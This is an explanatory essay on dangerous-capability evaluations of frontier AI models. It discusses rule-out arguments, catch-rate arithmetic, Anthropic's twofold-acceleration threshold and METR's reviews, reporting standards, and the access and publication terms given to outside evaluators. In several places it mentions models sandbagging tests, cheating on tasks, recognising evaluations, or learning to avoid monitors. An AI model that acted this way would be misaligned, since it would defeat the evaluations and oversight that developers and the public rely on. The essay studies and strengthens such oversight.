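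In the first version of its framework in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of further fine-tuning. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks but hadn't reached the critical level. The company thought a revised version might reach that level within months, and said it had sped up its work on protections. The warning worked as intended, because the company acted before it believed the model was dangerous.

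### The argument behind a rule-out claim

A developer that wants to claim a model is below a threshold has to argue from a failed test to a missing ability. The argument needs five premises:

| Premise | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover steps that the harm can't do without | The attacker avoids the tested step, hires someone for it, or gets help from another model |
| The testers drew out the model's abilities at least as well as an attacker would | A better scaffold, a larger token budget or further training |
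| The model did not hold back | Sandbagging, or refusals that look like failures |
| The grading was sound | An unsolvable task, a grader that rejects right answers, or a crash that counts as a failure |
| Failure in the test carries over to real use | A person who fills in the gaps, more time, live internet access, or improvements after the test |

The argument can fail if any one of its five premises is false. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 95% confident in all five, the developer needs about 99% confidence in each. Few developers could defend that figure for the premise about elicitation, let alone the one about sandbagging.

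Writing down the premises at least lets a reviewer say which one is wrong. Anthropic does this for part of its August report. Its argument about misaligned models begins with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

### How much a clean result is worth

How reassuring a pass should be depends on how often the test catches dangerous models, how often it wrongly flags safe ones, and how likely the model seemed to be dangerous before testing.

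If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, meaning over a threshold, the prior probability that any one of them is dangerous is 20%. A test that wrongly flags 5% of the 800 safe models lets the other 760 pass. If it catches 60% of the dangerous models, 80 of those pass too, so 80 of the 840 models that pass are dangerous, or about 9.5%. If it catches 95%, only 10 of the 770 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1.3%.

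The catch rate of 60% isn't especially pessimistic. If a test catches a dangerous model only when five independent premises are all true, and each is 90% likely, its catch rate is about 60%. Passing such a test cuts the estimated risk that the model is dangerous by only about half, which isn't nearly enough to rule it out.

The same result also means less as models improve, because the prior rises:

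| Chance that the model is dangerous before the test | After a pass, if the test catches 60% | After a pass, if the test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

A developer that has used one test for two years may therefore be relying on it too much, even if the test has not changed. In practice, the catch rate often falls too, for instance if the test keeps an old token budget.

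A second test helps if it has different weaknesses. Negative results on two independent tests that each catch 60% of cases would lower the 20% prior to about 4.2%. If both tests use the same poor scaffold, they will miss the same models, and the second negative result will add almost no evidence.

Testers can also lower the score that counts as an alarm. Suppose this raises the catch rate from 60% to 95% but also raises false alarms from 5% to 30%. A model that passes then has about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, nearly as low as if false alarms had stayed at 5%. However, 240 safe models, instead of 40, get protections they don't need. The low chance of danger after a pass is a reason to set an early-warning level low, but companies dislike doing so because of the unneeded protections.

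All these inputs are guesses. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a real safety test catches, because nobody has a large set of models whose dangerous abilities are known. Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities give a rough estimate, but only for the kinds of hiding that the researchers thought of. The calculation is still useful because a developer has to state the catch rate it is assuming when it claims to have ruled something out.

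### Anthropic's twofold-acceleration threshold

AI that speeds up AI research is a harder case, because the risk doesn't depend on a single model passing or failing a task. The fear is that each model will help build a better one faster than anyone can check whether the new one is safe. METR had objected to Anthropic's February argument, which relied mainly on a staff survey, partly on the grounds that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for acceleration itself.

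The threshold has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic.

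In its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but the private text added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators.

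In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to the newsletter thezvi, but Anthropic still did not consider the threshold met. On 5 November, METR assessed the August claim in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed what it calls the company's early-warning threshold.

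Those two findings are compatible, since an early-warning level is supposed to come before the danger. METR objected to how Anthropic had reported the number, suggesting that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That seems right, because with any realistic margin of error, an estimate of 1.97 leaves close to an even chance that the true figure is above 2, or somewhat less if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high.

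### Why the measurements could not settle it

The most detailed public evidence in METR's wider investigation is a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

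That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

A measurement this rough can't distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, so the answer depends on the standard of proof. If Anthropic has to act once it can't rule out a doubling, it should have acted as soon as the top of the interval passed 2. If it has to act only when it is sure of a doubling, even METR's figures from November aren't enough. The first rule makes more sense for an early warning, because acting a few months too soon costs money and slows the company somewhat, while acting too late could leave it with models it can't secure.

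The baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the early part of its record. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

Whether the result meets the threshold also depends on how much of the speed-up comes from AI. If METR's rough figure of 80% applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7, which would fall short of a threshold that required AI to double progress by itself. Cotra's reading is easier to satisfy, because it requires total progress to double and the increase to be plausibly attributable to AI.

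The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark trend wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact, 80,000 Hours reports.

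Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders can't see the evidence to check it. The public data offers a better answer to Ord. Anthropic's newer, unreleased models stayed on the steeper line after Mythos, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, though a few data points can't rule out Ord's reading. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, possibly because Anthropic was catching up with them.

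### What a doubling would mean

Cotra thinks the threshold has already been crossed, and that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. She reasons that progress comes mainly from more training compute and better algorithms. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so better algorithms must have.

If total progress doubles while computing power contributes at its old rate, the contribution from algorithms has to more than double. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four, algorithms must now contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two units and computing power one, algorithms must now contribute five, which is 2.5 times their old rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share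 of it.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, and finding better algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast, which is her range, takes four to nine times as much labour if experimental computing power stays the same. She raises this to roughly ten times because new ideas get harder to find, and calls the estimate very uncertain.

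That is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's staff polls, but the agreement is weak support because the polls are poor evidence and the model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, if labour matters more than experimental computing power, a smaller gain produces the same speed-up. Cotra's argument is better at explaining why staff could feel much more productive while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

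Whether the speed-up keeps growing matters more than whether it is 1.9 or 2.1. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The people it interviewed said AI had mostly assisted researchers so far, with some signs of more independent work to come.

### How Anthropic changed its answer

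Anthropic's position changed quickly in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a 2 November filing with the US securities regulator, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, after METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying they protected commercial secrets and avoided giving other companies "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy.

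An updated filing on 10 November indicated that the threshold should count as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report. Anthropic based this on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It did not claim that its models could improve themselves without people.

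The filing settles whether Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed, but not when that happened. The words "or expect" in the policy make an earlier date more likely, because a company that measures 1.97 and sees the figure rising has good reason to expect 2. A defender of the August report could answer that Anthropic believed its own estimate was too high, and that the newest models, which made the trend clearer, weren't finished when the report's coverage ended.

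The consequences of crossing the threshold are less clear. Anthropic had planned that by then it would make its models much harder to steal and monitor activity throughout its AI development. In the filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Can evaluations carry these decisions?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart wrote *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risk of losing control of AI. They accept that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain ability, and that with enough effort testers can assess some kinds of misuse. But they argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, reliably forecast what later models will do, or robustly assess the danger from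 a system that acts on its own. They conclude that evaluations are valuable but shouldn't be the main way of making AI safe.

Events in 2026 support them on forecasting. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies these risks professionally, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year. A company that had based its early-warning gap on that forecast would have made the gap far too small.

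Their point about upper limits is correct if the standard is proof, but a developer only needs the remaining chance of danger to be low enough for the decision at hand. Even the weaker test in the earlier example helps with that. Among the 1,000 models, it catches 120 of the 200 dangerous ones, though it also leads the developer to restrict 40 safe ones. Without it, the developer would have to release all 1,000 with ordinary protections or restrict them all. Wide margins improve the odds further, because a test that catches 60% of dangerous models near the threshold will usually catch more of those far beyond it.

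This defence assumes that the developer would have been less careful without the test. If the developer would have given all 1,000 models extra protections but uses the test to justify relaxing them, it will release 80 dangerous models with only ordinary protections because of the test. A pass should therefore lead to only a modest relaxation unless the model is far below the threshold, and developers should keep protections that require little money or effort.

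The defence is also weaker for models that might act against their developers, since they may recognise the test and behave differently. In those cases, developers need protections that would work even if the result were wrong, such as monitoring and limits on what the model can access.

The case of Anthropic's acceleration threshold supports both sides. Having a threshold gave the company a reason to measure its own progress and let outsiders examine the figures, and within three months it had changed its public position. But the public report in August did not indicate how close the estimate was to the threshold. A company following the cautious rule would have begun its extra protections then, while Anthropic was still working out in November what the threshold required.

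## Reading published reports and checking them from outside

Outsiders learned how close Anthropic's August estimate came to a twofold speed-up only because METR had read the private report, as Brinsa describes. Most readers never get such help and have to judge a safety claim from what the developer chose to publish.

### What a stranger needs to know

Suppose the developer in the water-company example publishes one sentence: "Our model captured 6 of 40 flags, well below our threshold." A more useful version might read:

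> We tested the 3 March version of the model, with refusals trained out and all filters off. It had one attempt at each of 40 networks, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a scaffold that let it type commands but not keep notes. A program checked the flags. Security specialists captured 31 flags, working for four hours on each network. If the model had captured 20 flags, we would have restricted hacking help to vetted customers. Two networks crashed, and we counted both as failures.

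Critics can use these details to object that the token limit is low for a recent model, that a patient attacker would try more than once, and that notes are easy to add. A second team that allowed repeated attempts and added notes captured 23 flags. The specialists' score also shows that people can solve at least 31 of the networks, and crashes explain at most two of the model's 34 failures.

The most useful details in a report may be the threshold score that would change the developer's decision and what the developer would do if a model crossed it. A developer that hasn't stated that threshold can call almost any score reassuring.

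### A complaint from 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support the companies' claims about safety. The companies often published strong scores without explaining why those scores meant a model wasn't too dangerous. He also thought they were underestimating their models' capabilities, and that outsiders couldn't tell by how much.

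One of Stein-Perlman's cases was OpenAI's report on o3, which gave results from four biology tests. OpenAI described one test as nearly saturated, and by his account the model matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI still said its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and didn't explain what result would have shown that they could. OpenAI later told METR that it had internal thresholds for gpt-oss. If it also had them for o3, its mistake was not reporting them, but readers couldn't tell whether they existed.

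Another case concerned elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so the two testers' results for one model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's results for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, which may explain the difference, but it didn't say why they weren't comparable. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked his elicitation examples because there was too little public information for a systematic check, so they don't show how common the problem was.

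He also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much. They did in at least one case, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out danger from its test results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, does give a reason for its conclusion. Its summary argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying alignment properties. A reader can check that argument for weaknesses. One is the word "overall", because a model can be equal on average and still be better at the one skill that matters for a particular harm. Any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would also weaken the argument, so a careful reader would check both reports.

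Reviewers with more access have found similar weaknesses. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was very low but not negligible, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In May, METR reviewed the argument about automated research and again accepted the conclusion, but did not accept the reasoning behind it.

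So the complaint that companies don't explain their conclusions is partly out of date, at least for Anthropic, but the complaint that the evidence doesn't support those conclusions still has merit.

### Scoring the reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, turns such complaints into a checklist. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria, covering the threat, how the test is built and graded, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

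STREAM rates how well developers describe a test, so a developer could earn full marks for a clear description even if the test is useless.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. For the test on which each did best, Anthropic's report on Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

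All three reports missed seven of the criteria. None included a sample question, fully described elicitation, or named a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions. But each of the other 16 criteria was partly met by at least one company, so the companies could have improved a lot just by copying each other.

These scores need to be read with some caution. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, though they let the companies' safety teams dispute the scores. The companies also published their reports before STREAM existed, and the scores can't be used to rank the reports that companies publish now.

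Leaving out a detail about a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which looks like no progress, but it had used a format with one right answer per question. When SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later made the models identify every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hit its ceiling. This was hardly a lapse by OpenAI, which did state the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one. Still, it shows why reports should explain what a format can't detect.

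Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to the chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This considerably changes how the results look, but the experts took the harder format of the virology test, so that comparison favors Gemini.

### What developers can reasonably withhold

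Some details are dangerous to publish. A sample question about a difficult step in making a pathogen might help someone with that step, and a full description of how testers got past a filter would help attackers. Publishing test questions also risks contamination.

As a compromise, STREAM allows developers to leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. When Reed and colleagues scored the reports, they accepted such a statement in place of the missing details if the developer said it had left them out for safety.

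Contamination is a weaker excuse for publishing no questions. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether these required recalling facts or planning a series of steps. One sample question, with words blacked out if necessary, would have settled that. Anthropic could then have dropped that question from later tests, losing 3% of the set.

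Commercial secrets are harder to deal with, because the secret information may be the evidence readers need. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed-up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they can't judge how good that evidence is.

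In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more broadly to relying on private checks. Auditors can verify a claim when the company has stated it in a standard form and there is an accepted way to test it. She argues that neither condition holds for the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they can't inspect.

That limits what the STREAM compromise can do. An institute can confirm that 33 hidden questions match their description, since any competent biologist would probably give the same answer, but it can't settle in private whether a model is too dangerous to release, because experts disagree about how to judge this. METR's team had some disagreements about Anthropic's speed-up, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

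### How much outside evaluators get to see

"Independently tested" can mean a few days of sending prompts to a model or months inside the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
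| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | See all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe, from their own reading of the Code, that their access levels match its three standards, which run from "best practice" through "the state of the art" to "more innovative" processes.

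AL1 can be more useful than it sounds because it can include access to a helpful-only model and to the model's written reasoning. But it doesn't let evaluators train the model, and training was how the examiners exposed Cedar, the sandbagging model in the contest described earlier.

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues point to remedies that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and document rooms on the company's premises. Evaluators can also run some tests on a model's internals through an interface, without holding the weights. Cryptographic methods could let evaluators check a model without seeing secrets, but they are still too slow for routine use on large models.

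An evaluator's level of access to a model doesn't always match its level of information about the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, and answers to a questionnaire. METR accessed the models only through an ordinary programming interface, as in AL1, but had much more than minimal information.

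Anthropic went further in October by giving METR what *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Reports would be clearer if they described the two kinds of access separately instead of giving a single level.

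Access to a company's systems matters because testing the model alone can't answer some questions. If a new model misbehaves less, its training may have improved it, or may have taught it to avoid the company's monitors. METR considers it impossible to tell which happened from an ordinary pre-release test.

METR has also asked for conditions that place little burden on developers. According to NDTV, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The interviews could be especially useful, since an employee who doubts the official account is unlikely to say so in front of a manager.

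### What a short deadline leaves out

Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Some evaluators get more than 20 business days, and others get no access until the public does. In the institute's three-tier pilot, the automated tests alone took a few days, so testers with less than a week would have little time left for in-depth testing.

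Suppose a set of tests takes two days to run and one day to review. With five days, evaluators who find a broken tool on the third day can fix it and rerun everything, but they won't have time to read the new transcripts. With 20 days, they could complete the cycle six times. A short window is most likely to make a model look less capable than it is, because the early runs have the bugs and poor prompts, but it can also leave a false alarm uncorrected.

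Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch. Developers can reduce this burden by letting evaluators keep using the same version of the model after release, so that they can finish the slow work and repeat any surprising result. This wouldn't help if evaluators missed something in the first week that should have stopped the release. METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted about 11 weeks, but it examined the company's progress and didn't hold up a particular launch.

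### Who can change the text

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and reports that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. METR also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and for that reason warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

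METR had accepted the same condition for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR's Lucas Sato has listed some of the material redacted from another report on an OpenAI model, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He says that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

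These assurances are believable, partly because METR has published findings that the companies must have disliked, such as its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. But a right to block publication can influence evaluators even if nobody uses it. They may leave out a finding because they expect the company to block it, and that omission wouldn't appear in any list of redactions.

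Money is less of a concern with METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it discloses that companies have given it access and tokens. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent. They shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard, but it can't do this work without access, and the companies choose who gets it.

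Anthropic's newer terms are better. The company can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may challenge them in public without revealing what they cover. These terms don't apply to every evaluator. NDTV describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier for its review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. When an outside group has reviewed a report, readers should therefore check which terms applied.

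### Ten questions for a published result

The table applies ten questions to METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the result that depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating.

| Question | What the post provides |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly is the claim? | The model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and doesn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The post makes no claim about biological weapons. |
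| 2. Which version did the testers use, and with which protections? | METR had the final model and the "railfree" version. It doesn't specify which one produced the time horizon. |
| 3. How hard did they try to bring out its abilities? | METR used its standard scaffold. It also had OpenAI's set-up guide, but gives no comparison between scaffolds. |
| 4. What was the budget? | The post gives no limit on tokens or time. |
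| 5. How many tasks were there, and how many were hard enough to matter? | The set has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take people eight hours or longer, according to METR's description of it. |
| 6. What is the comparison? | Skilled people's working times, and the abilities of other leading models. |
| 7. How did they grade the runs? | Cheating counted as failure, and METR shows how the estimate changes under two other rules. It doesn't give the cheating rate. |
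| 8. How uncertain is the result? | Very. The standard estimate is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40, and METR doesn't consider it robust. |
| 9. What result would have changed the conclusion? | The post doesn't name one. |
| 10. Who could have changed or blocked the text? | OpenAI, for anything that relied on non-public information. |

METR does best on questions 7 and 8. A less careful tester could have published only the 11.3-hour figure, and few readers would have suspected a problem.

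The answer to question 9 is the most serious gap. METR's conclusion didn't rest on its own estimates, so it is hard to say what result from its test would have reversed that conclusion. A government deciding whether to rely on the post could ask OpenAI for the benchmark scores it gave METR and the figure at which OpenAI would have called the model Critical.
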